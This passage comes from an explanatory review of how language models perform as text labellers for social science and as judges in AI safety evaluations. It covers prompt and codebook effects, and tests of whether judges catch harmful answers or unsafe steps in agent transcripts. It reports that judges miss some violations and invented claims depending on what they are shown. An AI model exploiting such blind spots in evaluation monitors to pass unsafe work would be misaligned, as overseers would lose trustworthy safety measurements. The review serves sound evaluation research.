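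The models clearly responded to the definitions, but these totals don't show that the right texts changed label. A model given a narrow definition might just apply the label less often to texts of every kind. To check, a researcher could write pairs of insults that differ only in whether they target a group identity. Under the narrow definition, only the insults without a group target should lose the label.

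The correct definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% with the label name alone to 82.0%, and one of the wrong definitions did slightly better, at 82.6%. The dataset's coders may not have followed the written definition closely, in which case a model that did would score lower.

Definitions, worked examples and automated prompt revision together corrected only 34.8% of the answers that models had got wrong with the name alone, and 20.8% of the wrong answers given with more than 90% confidence. Some of these errors were probably mistakes in the reference labels, which no prompt should fix. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, so researchers can't use low confidence to detect a wrong definition.

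Casanova and colleagues suggest a quick check before labelling starts. The researcher asks each candidate model to explain the concept in its own words, and a program measures how similar the explanation is to the codebook's definition. Across 54 combinations of model and dataset, models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). The check is useful for choosing between models, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace testing the labels.

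Some evidence suggests that newer models respond to definitions too. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a vague codebook, most of the recent models improved, which would be surprising if they were relying on the label name alone. However, this result comes from a single codebook.

A definition also has to cover the hard cases before any model can follow it. Tai and Li recommend reading five to ten texts behind each recurring error to find its source. If the codebook rule is clear and supports the reference label, the model is at fault. If the rule supports the model's answer, the reference label is suspect. If the rule is incomplete or contradicts itself, the researcher should rewrite it and test the new version on fresh texts. In both codebooks they examined, including BFRS, rewriting reduced the errors it was meant to fix.

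### Definitions hidden in examples and training data

Worked examples in a prompt can also teach a model how to use a label. But in an early study, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues found that models often did about as well with randomly labeled examples as with correctly labeled ones. Casanova and colleagues take this to mean that models learned the answer format and the range of possible labels more than which texts went with which label.

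For each new text, Mishra and colleagues added the most similar hand-labelled texts to the prompt as examples. On the Pakistani reports, this raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.55 to 0.77. Most of the gain came from the examples' labels. Giving each text the most common label among its examples, without using a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement on the Pakistani reports and the manifestos.

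They then gave every definition a new name. When the examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B's F1 under the new scheme was about 0.02. When the examples' labels changed to match the definitions, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. This doesn't necessarily contradict Min and colleagues. Random labels contain no consistent pattern, so a model may fall back on what it learned in training, whereas consistently changed labels give it a new rule to follow. The later study also used examples selected for their similarity to each text, which probably made them more influential.

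Fine-tuning a model on hand-labelled texts raises the same concern. It produced the largest gains in *Codebook LLMs*, where Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistani reports rose from 0.53 to 0.82. But the fine-tuned models did poorly on new codebooks, even after training on several others. Halterman and Keith conclude that the models had learned particular codebooks instead of learning to follow codebooks in general.

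The swap tests support that conclusion. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each of the three datasets and then swapped the names. In all six cases, the model kept the original label more often than it had before fine-tuning, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The share of answers that followed the swapped definition changed by −4 to +2 points.

Suppose the Port Ellery researcher counts strikes as protests when hand-labeling 1,000 articles, then fine-tunes a model on them. If the researcher later changes only the codebook to exclude strikes, the model may well keep counting them. The researcher would also need to relabel the strike stories in the training data and in any prompt examples.

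### Order and wording

Changing the order of the categories changed the labels in Halterman and Keith's tests, although order should make no difference. In tests by He and colleagues, reversing the entries of a short codebook changed 25.5% of labels, and reversing those of a detailed one changed 21.2%. When the prompt had worked examples but no definitions, just reversing the list of permitted labels changed 35.4%. Because He and colleagues had turned off random sampling, ordinary variation between runs is an unlikely explanation.

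With the detailed codebook, reversing the order changed about one label in five, but accuracy was almost the same before (0.619) and after (0.625). A researcher who compared only these two scores would miss the changes. They might have little effect on an average over the whole corpus, but they could distort a comparison between newspapers if the affected texts were more common in one of them. Researchers can check for this without hand labels by running the labeller with two or three different orders. The texts whose labels change are good candidates for human review.

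In *What's in a Prompt?*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues varied whether the prompt included definitions, whether it asked for an explanation, how long it was and what form the answer should take. Small changes could greatly alter how often each label appeared, so the number of protests counted in a corpus may depend partly on how the researcher worded the prompt. Researchers could also reach false findings by trying several prompts.

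McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested several of these choices together. They compared six open models released up to mid-2025 on four political science tasks, using the same hardware and compression level for each. They also varied model size, prompt style, and whether the prompt included worked examples. Some prompts were plain, some gave the model a persona such as an expert coder, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning.

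No model, prompt style or use of examples was best on every task. Mid-sized models often matched or beat the largest in the same family. Personas and step-by-step reasoning sometimes improved results and sometimes worsened them. When He and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning to their detailed codebook, macro F1 fell from 0.633 to 0.477.

McLaren and colleagues found that the effect of each choice depended heavily on the others. A persona might improve one model's labels and worsen another's, so testing it on a single model wouldn't show whether it helps with others. Researchers can't safely copy a prompt that worked on a different task or with a different model. McLaren and colleagues recommend comparing the realistic options on a hand-labelled sample from the researcher's own project.

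## Do model judges respond to the right changes in an AI system's output?

When a developer reports that an AI system gave harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests, another model often decided which answers counted as harmful. Model judges also decide whether an answer is biased and whether an agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps) did its job safely. Developers use these results when deciding what to release, so a judge's errors can make a dangerous system look safe or a safe one look dangerous.

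The rate can also change when the answers stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge answers to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judging prompt, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version, and GPT-4.1's from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of the variation came from requests about copyrighted material, where the average rate varied by 39.6 percentage points. In every other category it varied by 5.4 points or less. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

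Editing the answers is more informative, because the researcher knows in advance how the verdict should respond.

### Layout, meaning and length

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from RAND, a US research organisation, that makes such edits. The tool reverses an answer so that the correct label changes. It also alters the layout (blank lines, extra spaces or indentation), paraphrases the answer, or makes it longer or shorter, none of which should change the label. It also submits the same answer to the judge several times.

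They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on answers from HarmBench, FORTRESS (requests that threaten national security or public safety) and PERSUADE (school essays scored 1 to 6). The table gives the average percentage of verdicts that matched the expected label.

| Edit | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |
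| Layout, three kinds | 72.5 to 82.5 | 50.0 to 61.7 | 35.0 to 52.5 |
| Paraphrase | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Longer | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| Shorter | 72.5 | not reported | 47.5 |
| Reversed answer | 50.0 | 63.3 | not used |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes reduce reliability more than changes in wording or meaning. Layout changes produced the lowest averages on HarmBench and PERSUADE, but on FORTRESS the judges performed better with new layouts than with paraphrases or reversed answers.

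The PERSUADE result is also weaker than it looks, because the judges matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time when nothing had changed. Averaged over the four judges, scores were off by 0.83 points on repeated runs with no change, 0.95 on paraphrases, and 1.30, 0.50 and 0.68 on the three layout changes. By size of error, however, only one of the layout changes did worse than no change.

The tool compares each verdict with the expected label, not with the judge's own verdict on the unedited answer. A judge that disagreed with the original label would therefore fail a layout test even if the new layout didn't change its verdict.

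Each test used only 10 to 16 items, to limit the cost and keep the number of edits small enough for people to review. If a judge is right on 5 of 10 items, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 19% to 81%. Samples this small can reveal a severe fault, such as a judge that ignores most reversed answers, but they can't reliably rank judges or kinds of edit.

### Edited agent transcripts

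The same caution applies to RAND's test on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. Dev and colleagues edited 16 transcripts to violate the grading criteria and another 16 to meet them. They used Claude Opus 4.5 in place of Sonnet 4.5 because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its written reasoning. Opus was right on 68.75% of the transcripts edited to violate the criteria and 93.75% of those edited to meet them. In the same order, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each scored 87.5% and 93.75%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% and 75%.

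Opus missed five violations and wrongly flagged one corrected transcript. This may mean it overlooks subtle violations, but a gap at least this large between the two error counts would arise by chance about 17% of the time. Opus missed only three more violations than the other judges. People also had to revise 14 of the 16 transcripts with introduced violations, partly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered with writing them.

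Two larger studies compare each faulty transcript with the correct one from which it was made. They subtract the share of correct originals that the judge flags from the share of faulty transcripts that it flags, the same paired difference used earlier to test famous names. A judge that flags everything would look excellent if it were tested only on faulty transcripts. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small judge flagged 99% of faulty customer-service transcripts but also flagged all 100 correct ones.

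Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, introduced 416 errors into correct transcripts of agents working with real patients' anonymised health records on a test server. Examples include a dose ten times too high and a skipped laboratory check. Six open models judged the transcripts, and Ghafouri varied how much they could see. For errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged, the table gives the results under one instruction, which asked the judge to examine each step.

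| What the judge saw | Paired difference | Correct transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 point | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 46 points | 39% |
| Also the health record's responses | 81 points | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 81 points | 6% |

When the judge saw only the final answer, the result was inevitable because the text was the same in both versions. A developer who gives a judge only the final answer therefore can't detect a skipped check, however capable the judge is. The record's responses helped most with false alarms, probably because without them the judge couldn't tell whether an order was justified. The agent's reasoning didn't help overall and lowered detection of misreported clinical values by 18 points.

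A judge's instructions also affect which faults it detects. When Mohammadi showed a 14-billion-parameter judge every step but asked only about the reply, the paired difference on faults that left the reply unchanged was 69 points. When the prompt asked the judge to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct transcripts. However, it often missed promises that the agent had invented in its reply. It flagged one of the four invented sentences every time, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 transcripts.

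Both studies used artificial faults, so their results are better evidence of what information a judge needs than of how many real errors it would catch.

### Spelling mistakes and measured bias

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, found that spelling affects some judges' verdicts on social bias, though it shouldn't. They used 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype. For example, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The judge decides whether the answer picks one of the two named people or neither. Ryu and colleagues added typos or informal spellings, or removed punctuation, and compared each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the clean text. Comparing each judge with itself avoids the problem with RAND's comparison.

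The table shows the results with typos in about three words out of ten.

| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Typos raised the share of answers that Llama-3.1-8B labelled biased from about 45% to 51%. If typos only made judges less accurate, one might expect labels to change in both directions. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a neutral verdict requires the judge to process the whole answer, while one fragment left intact can be enough for a verdict of bias. A researcher who used Llama-3.1-8B to compare edited articles with forum posts full of typos could find a gap of 6 percentage points that came entirely from the spelling. With GPT-5.4 the rate would change by less than 0.2 points, so choosing a stronger judge largely removes this problem.

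The 3,822 answers come from only 42 questions, repeated with different pairs of names. But for Llama-3.1-8B, changes towards bias outnumbered changes away from it in 41 of the 42 questions when typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation were combined. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a few odd questions.

"Biased" here means the judge labeled the answer as picking one person, whether or not the choice fitted a stereotype. A judge might also have matched a misspelled name to the wrong option. Nobody checked whether the noisy texts kept their meaning, although the rules were designed not to add or remove content words.

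### Answers made worse by known amounts

Judges that give scores need a different test, because their scores should keep falling as an answer gets worse. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) took correct answers to 100 questions and made each one less accurate in four steps. One answer says Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776. The altered versions change the date to August 5, 1776, then to August 5, 1781. Later ones call Independence Day an unofficial event and replace British rule with Spanish rule.

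Six open judge models scored each version for factuality. Their scores correlated with the amount of damage at −0.62 to −0.74, where −1 would be ideal. Methods that split the answer into claims and compared each one with the correct answer did better, at −0.82 to −0.87. One of these methods used GPT-4o-mini, and the others combined an open model with a small model trained to recognise whether one sentence implies another. Larger judges were not clearly better, since a model with 14 billion parameters did as well as one with 70 billion.

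This is a good reason to check claims one at a time when every detail matters. But the test favours that method, because it measures damage by the number of altered facts, which is close to what claim-by-claim methods count. For example, the question about the Declaration was "Who did the United States win its independence from?", and the answer remains Britain until the last version. A judge that gave all the earlier versions the same score would be right about whether they answered the question, but would score worse on the test for doing so. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some edits leave the main fact intact.

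### Other languages

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) also damages good answers, but asks the judge to choose between the original and the damaged version. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, was given each pair in both orders. It chose the original 81.5% of the time in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. It reached the same verdict in both orders for only 48% of pairs in Swahili and 63% in English.

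KC combines accuracy, consistency and bias into one reliability score, which was 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. The paper reports this gap as 23 points, but it is 16.4. The study used one small judge and only ten original answers per language, so it gives a reason to test judges in Swahili but doesn't reliably measure how much worse they are. The edits may also differ between languages. For example, one edit removes capitalised words, but the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters.

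Translating the same answers allows a fairer comparison. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges label 356 answers in English and in machine translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. On requests about violence, crime and similar harms, each judge labelled refusals consistently across languages, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.99. Labels for whether the answer was safe were less consistent, with an alpha of 0.37 to 0.80. Translation errors could explain some of the differences, but they are unlikely to be the main cause, because the judges labelled refusals very consistently on the same translations.

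### Variance that ordinary intervals omit

A published harmful rate usually comes with a confidence interval, if it has one, that reflects only the number of answers tested. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds the variation that comes from the choice of judge and prompt. With *N* answers, *V* prompt wordings, *M* judges and *R* repeated runs, the variance of the estimated rate is

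$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item,prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item,judge}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt,judge}}}{VM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{other}}}{NVM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{NVMR}.$$

The terms with two subscripts cover cases such as judges disagreeing about particular answers, or a new wording making one judge stricter and another more lenient. Messing's full formula has two more terms for temperature. Adding more answers reduces every term that has *N* in the denominator, but not the variance due to the judge or the prompt.

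Suppose a judge labels 10% of 400 answers harmful. The item variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which gives an ordinary margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Now suppose the standard deviation of the rates is 3 points between judges and 1 point between prompts, and ignore the remaining terms.

| Design | Ordinary margin | Margin with judge and prompt variance |
|---|---|---|
| 400 answers, one judge, one prompt | ± 2.9 | ± 6.9 |
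| 40,000 answers, one judge, one prompt | ± 0.3 | ± 6.2 |
| 400 answers, three judges, three prompts | ± 2.9 | ± 4.6 |

Collecting a hundred times as many answers barely helps, while adding two judges and two prompts cuts the margin by a third.

Messing estimated these variances for 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, which also funded the work. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%, but differences in how wording affected each judge accounted for 12.4%. The smaller figure seems to conflict with Zhang's results, but Zhang's main experiment used only one judge, so it would have picked up both effects. It also included many copyright requests, which were unusually sensitive to wording.

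More data can make an ordinary confidence interval less trustworthy. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, using three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average of all 15 combinations only 78% of the time. Averaging the combinations also raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two answers directly.

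Whether to use the wider interval depends on the claim. If a safety standard specifies one judge and one prompt, the choice of judge adds no uncertainty to a score under that standard, and Messing accepts that the wider intervals are too cautious for a fixed panel. The wider intervals are appropriate for a claim that a system is harmful 10% of the time regardless of which judge is used. Neither interval accounts for an error that all the judges share.

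### Clear cases and modelled errors

However, there is good evidence that judges do well when the question is clear and has two possible answers. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), every prompted judge tested scored above 0.9 out of 1 at distinguishing refusals and other safe responses from unsafe ones. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the six judges agreed closely with each other on whether an answer to a request about violence or crime was a refusal, with an alpha of about 0.9 in every language.

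But a yes-or-no question can still be unclear. The same six judges also gave yes-or-no answers on whether advice in regulated fields such as finance was safe, and their alpha was about zero. They were using different definitions of "safe": Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges labelled most of it safe. In *HarmMetric Eval*, judges overrated the harmfulness of answers such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. In Messing's AILuminate sample, 94% of answers were safe and the judges disagreed mostly about the other 6%, so a judge can be right about almost every answer and still give a misleading harmful rate.

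A stronger reply is that researchers can measure a judge's errors and allow for them. Let *θ* be the true harmful rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags (its true-positive rate) and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags (its false-positive rate). The judge will flag a share

$$q = \theta\,\text{TPR} + (1-\theta)\,\text{FPR}, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

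If the judge flags 13.5% of answers, with a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, the true rate of harmful answers is 10%. When harm is rare, the estimate is much more sensitive to errors in the FPR than in the TPR. Overstating the FPR by 3 points would lower the estimate to 6.7%, while overstating the TPR by 3 points would lower it only to 9.7%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate all three quantities together from a small hand-labelled set and a large set that only the judge has labelled. They choose the values that maximise the log-likelihood

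$$\sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\log p_{ab} + m_1\log q + m_0\log(1-q).$$

The sum covers the four combinations of a human label *a* and a judge label *b*, where 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless. For each combination, *n* is the number of hand-labelled answers and *p* is its probability. For example, *n*₁₀ is the number of harmful answers that the judge missed, and *p*₁₀ is *θ* times (1 − TPR). The large set contains *m*₁ answers that the judge flagged and *m*₀ that it didn't.

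With few hand labels, the estimated error rates can take implausible values, so Shen and colleagues restrict them to a range based on the hand-labelled set. If the judge flagged 9 of the 10 answers that people called harmful, the method restricts its TPR to between about 71% and 94%. This can introduce a small bias, but it makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe AI answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods, including prediction-powered inference. A version that let the judge's error rates depend on its confidence reduced mean squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few hand labels. If the range is wrong, the bias can outweigh the benefit when there are many hand labels.

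The method so far handles only two labels, and it assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the hand-labelled set as in the rest. This assumption is reasonable if both sets are random samples of one system's answers. The rates may differ for another system, however, so a fair comparison of two systems needs hand labels for both.

A corrected rate also doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses controlled changes to help find them. It combines three warning signs: the panel of judges is uncertain, a judge's confidence doesn't fit the other judges' verdicts, or the verdicts change when the order of the answers or the grading instructions change. Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 19% to 37% of the time overall, and 6% to 24% of the time in the half of items with the fewest warning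 signs, so people could review the other half first. Simpler measures of uncertainty did almost as well on some benchmarks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the error rate in the safer half was 7.9% with the best simpler measure and 6.2% with the combined warning signs.

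## Do labelling errors change research conclusions, and does correction repair them?

In the invented newspaper example earlier, a labeller that was 90% accurate produced a false gap of 7 percentage points because it made more mistakes on one paper than on the other. To find out how often this happens in practice, Baumann and colleagues made thousands of such comparisons with real data, each once with human labels and once with a model's.

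### 2,361 comparisons

The study used 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, which included tweets, news articles, party manifestos and survey answers. Eighteen models, ranging from 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Gemma to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

Each of the 2,361 hypotheses was about a difference between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues tested each hypothesis with a logistic regression on the human labels, repeated it with the model's labels, and treated the human result as correct. They counted four kinds of error. The table illustrates each one with a comparison of protest coverage in two newspapers and gives the rates for the best and worst of the 18 models.

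| Error | Result with human labels | Result with the model's labels | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I (false positive) | No significant gap | Significant gap | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Type II (missed effect) | Significant gap | No significant gap | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Type S (wrong sign) | Second paper reports more protests | Second paper reports fewer | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Type M (wrong size) | Significant gap | Significant gap in the same direction, but of a different size | off by 40.5% on average | off by 77.1% on average |

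The Type I rate is the share of hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels for which the model's labels show one. The Type II and Type S rates are shares of the hypotheses with a significant difference in the human labels. Baumann and colleagues calculate the overall risk of a wrong conclusion by adding the three rates and dividing by two. This risk is 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models. A researcher who never reported any effect would also score 50%, because they would have no false positives but would miss every real effect.

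The share of published findings that are wrong depends on how many of the tested differences are real, so the 31% does not measure it. If half are real, GPT-4o's rates imply that about 68% of significant results would be real effects in the right direction. If only one in ten is real, the figure falls to about 21%.

Larger models missed fewer effects, but their false positive rates were hardly better. Every model's rate was between 25.7% and 32.7%, and the smallest Llama model did as well as the largest. This is probably because very poor labels are mostly noise, which seldom produces a significant difference (random labels gave false positives only 8% of the time). Better labels pick up real differences between the two groups of texts, but also any tendency of the model to treat the groups differently.

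The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on factuality and political ideology. A text may not show whether its claims are accurate or which party its author supports, so some of these failures may come from asking for labels that can't be inferred from the text.

Models that agreed better with the human labels usually had a lower risk, but on one task with children's essays, some configurations had a weighted F1 of 0.93 and a risk of 50%. If the category was rare, a labeller that almost never used it could produce both numbers.

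Baumann and colleagues also report that the risk was unrelated to how well human coders agreed. Their data can hardly test this, because the team had removed texts on which coders disagreed. Only five of the tasks with a known agreement score had less than perfect agreement.

### Choosing the result

For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination made it non-significant for 98.1% of hypotheses, and at least one reversed its direction for 68.3%. Some combination also nearly always gave the correct result, so a reader who sees only one result cannot tell whether the researcher tried several combinations to get it.

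The abstract attributes this to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases", which overstates the role of wording. A researcher would also need to choose freely among 18 models, some very weak, giving up to 126 combinations per hypothesis. With only the seven best models, a false positive was possible for 69.7% of hypotheses and a missed effect for 68.1%. Those rates are still high, and a reviewer would have no reason to object to any of those models.

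Baumann and colleagues then used a regression to predict which results would be wrong. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the risk by 0.3 percentage points, and shortening the instructions lowered it by 0.2. Together, these choices accounted for less than 1% of the variation the regression explained.

Prompts still matter. The regression held F1 constant, which removes the main way a better prompt would help, by making the labels more accurate. It also compared types of prompt, not individual wordings. For the same model and task, the best and worst prompts differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average. No type of prompt was reliably safer, but a particular wording could still change a result. *Comparing Zero-Shot Large Language Model Prompting with Human Coding of Theory Concepts*, which tested four models on student essays about criminology, similarly found that the choice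 of model affected agreement with human coders much more than the type of prompt did.

The best predictor was whether the human labels showed a significant difference, followed by the task and then by how close the result was to the significance threshold. When the *p*-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the false positive rate approached 70%.

Few researchers seem to have considered these risks. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested language models on social science labelling or gave advice about it. Eighty-five recommended using the models, at least under some conditions, and only four of the 93 mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions. The search terms included "benchmark" and "outperform", so the review may overrepresent papers in which models did well. Baumann and colleagues' list marks 48 of the 85 papers as covering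 validation and 37 as not covering it, but they write that 48 disregard it, so they seem to have reversed the figure.

### How reliable is the standard of comparison?

A model that copied the human labels exactly would have a risk of zero, since both regressions use the same texts. But if the human labels gave a *p*-value of 0.04 and the model's labels gave 0.06, this would count as a missed effect, even though the two estimates might be almost identical.

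Baumann and colleagues tested whether the model's estimate differed significantly from the human one. It did in 58% to 66% of the cases counted as wrong, depending on the model. In the rest, more than a third, the two estimates were not clearly different. However, they also differed significantly in 21% to 28% of the cases counted as correct, so comparing only the verdicts misses some distortion.

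The human result could itself be due to chance, so in a second check Baumann and colleagues estimated how likely each effect was to be real and recalculated the error rates. The overall risk changed little, but a larger share of the errors were false positives. GPT-4o's false positive rate rose from 19.7% to 31.3%, although the starting rate in the main results is 26.3%.

Only about half of the paper's "realistic" hypotheses compare groups that a researcher might study, such as male and female authors. The others split the texts by keyword, by length or at random. Some of the keywords were the ones that gave the largest difference in the labels, which adds unusually strong effects. Random splits can be related to a model's errors only by chance, so they should produce few false positives, and the false positive rate for meaningful groups is probably higher than the average. The 31% is therefore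 a poor estimate for any particular study.

Removing the texts on which coders disagreed probably made the models look better, because a real corpus contains such texts. But more than a dozen of the tasks had only one human label per text, so no texts could be removed for disagreement, and a coder's mistake would count against the model. It is unclear which effect is larger.

All 18 models date from 2024 or 2025, and today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4o. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only 5 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues take this as a sign that scaling alone won't solve the problem, but the Llama comparison is weak evidence about models from 2026, which differ from these in much more than size.

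### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, looked for differential error in a study of 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their local hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews for themes such as religious aspirations, secular aspirations and low educational ambitions. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 coded each question-and-answer pair separately, using a detailed definition and four worked examples for each code.

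Ashwin and colleagues tested whether a model's errors on each of 19 codes were related to the respondent's characteristics, such as refugee status, education, income and the sex of the eldest child. They found strong evidence of a relationship for many codes. When they ran the same test on small classifiers trained on the sociologists' codes, they found a relationship for only one.

This test can't show whether a model treated refugees and hosts differently. Suppose a labeller finds 60% of the true cases in both groups. The group with more true cases will also have more missed ones, so the errors will be related to group membership even though the labeller works equally well on both. Errors like these shrink a real difference but don't reverse it.

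Some of the results are harder to explain this way. In the sociologists' codes, refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than hosts did. With GPT-3.5's codes, the difference was reversed and not significant. Parents also appeared more likely to have low ambitions for a boy when GPT-3.5's codes were used. The sociologists' codes gave no evidence of this, and results from the classifiers, which covered more interviews, weakly suggested the opposite.

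GPT-3.5 also applied most codes too often, which distorted the overall results. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as common in GPT-3.5's.

The classifiers had an average F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5, but the comparison is uneven because the classifiers were trained on hundreds of coded interviews, while GPT-3.5 was given four examples per code. The result may reflect the value of hand-coded data as much as the weakness of language models, and GPT-3.5 is now very old. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) reached the same conclusion in the journal version after adding newer models, but the additions that Baumann and colleagues list, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, are both small.

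### Similar scores, different effects

Changing the model can change a result even when the models have similar accuracy. Yang and Wang compared models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models with similar accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 66% of the questions, or 16% to 38% among models that were more than 60% accurate.

This is compatible with evidence that models share many of their mistakes. If two models were each right on 70% of questions and made independent mistakes, they would disagree on at least 42% of questions, because exactly one of them would be right that often. The better models disagreed less than this, but often enough for the choice of model to matter.

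Yang and Wang then relabelled the data from two published studies. The first was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 children in 30 American schools. Human graders had scored the children's essays, and the programme raised social studies essay scores by 0.44. With eight language models as graders, the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. The benefit was significant with every model, so the basic conclusion held, but a school weighing the programme's cost could have seen an estimate less than half the original.

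Ordinary noise could explain part of the shortfall. If the effect is measured in standard deviations and a model's scores differ from the human scores only at random, the expected effect is the original effect multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores. Gemma-3-27B's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, which would give an effect of 0.29, but its actual estimate was 0.35. The model with the highest correlation, gpt-oss-120B at 0.73, gave a smaller effect than Gemma. Choosing the model that agrees best with people would therefore not have given the estimate closest to the original.

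The second study, of economic news on Russian state television, had found that the broadcaster tended to credit Russian officials with good news. Some models' labels reproduced this finding, but with others, officials appeared more likely to be blamed for bad news. The original labels came from crowd workers, so the human result is a less reliable standard here than in the trial.

### What correction costs

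Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 remedies, which differed in how the researcher chose texts to label by hand, which model labelled the rest, and how the researcher used the hand labels. The hand labels could replace the model's labels on the same texts, correct the estimate statistically, or serve as the only data.

Replacing some of the model's labels with human labels, without further correction, left a false positive rate of 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced it to about 10%. Gligorić and colleagues' correction method reached the intended 5% with 100 human labels, and Egami and colleagues' method also reduced false positives substantially. But the corrected analyses missed real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points, than analyses that mixed human and model labels without correction.

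Most of this loss probably comes from having few hand labels, not from a fault in the corrections. Suppose that 30% of the articles in one newspaper and 40% in another report a protest. A researcher has 1,000 articles from each newspaper. In both, the labeller correctly flags 90% of the articles that report a protest and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. The table gives the chance that a test at the 5% level, with the simplest form of the correction, detects the difference between the newspapers.

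| Labels used | Chance of finding the gap |
|---|---|
| Labeller only | 96% |
| 100 hand labels only | 18% |
| Labeller, corrected with 100 hand labels | 33% |
| 1,000 hand labels only | 92% |
| Labeller, corrected with 1,000 hand labels | 98% |

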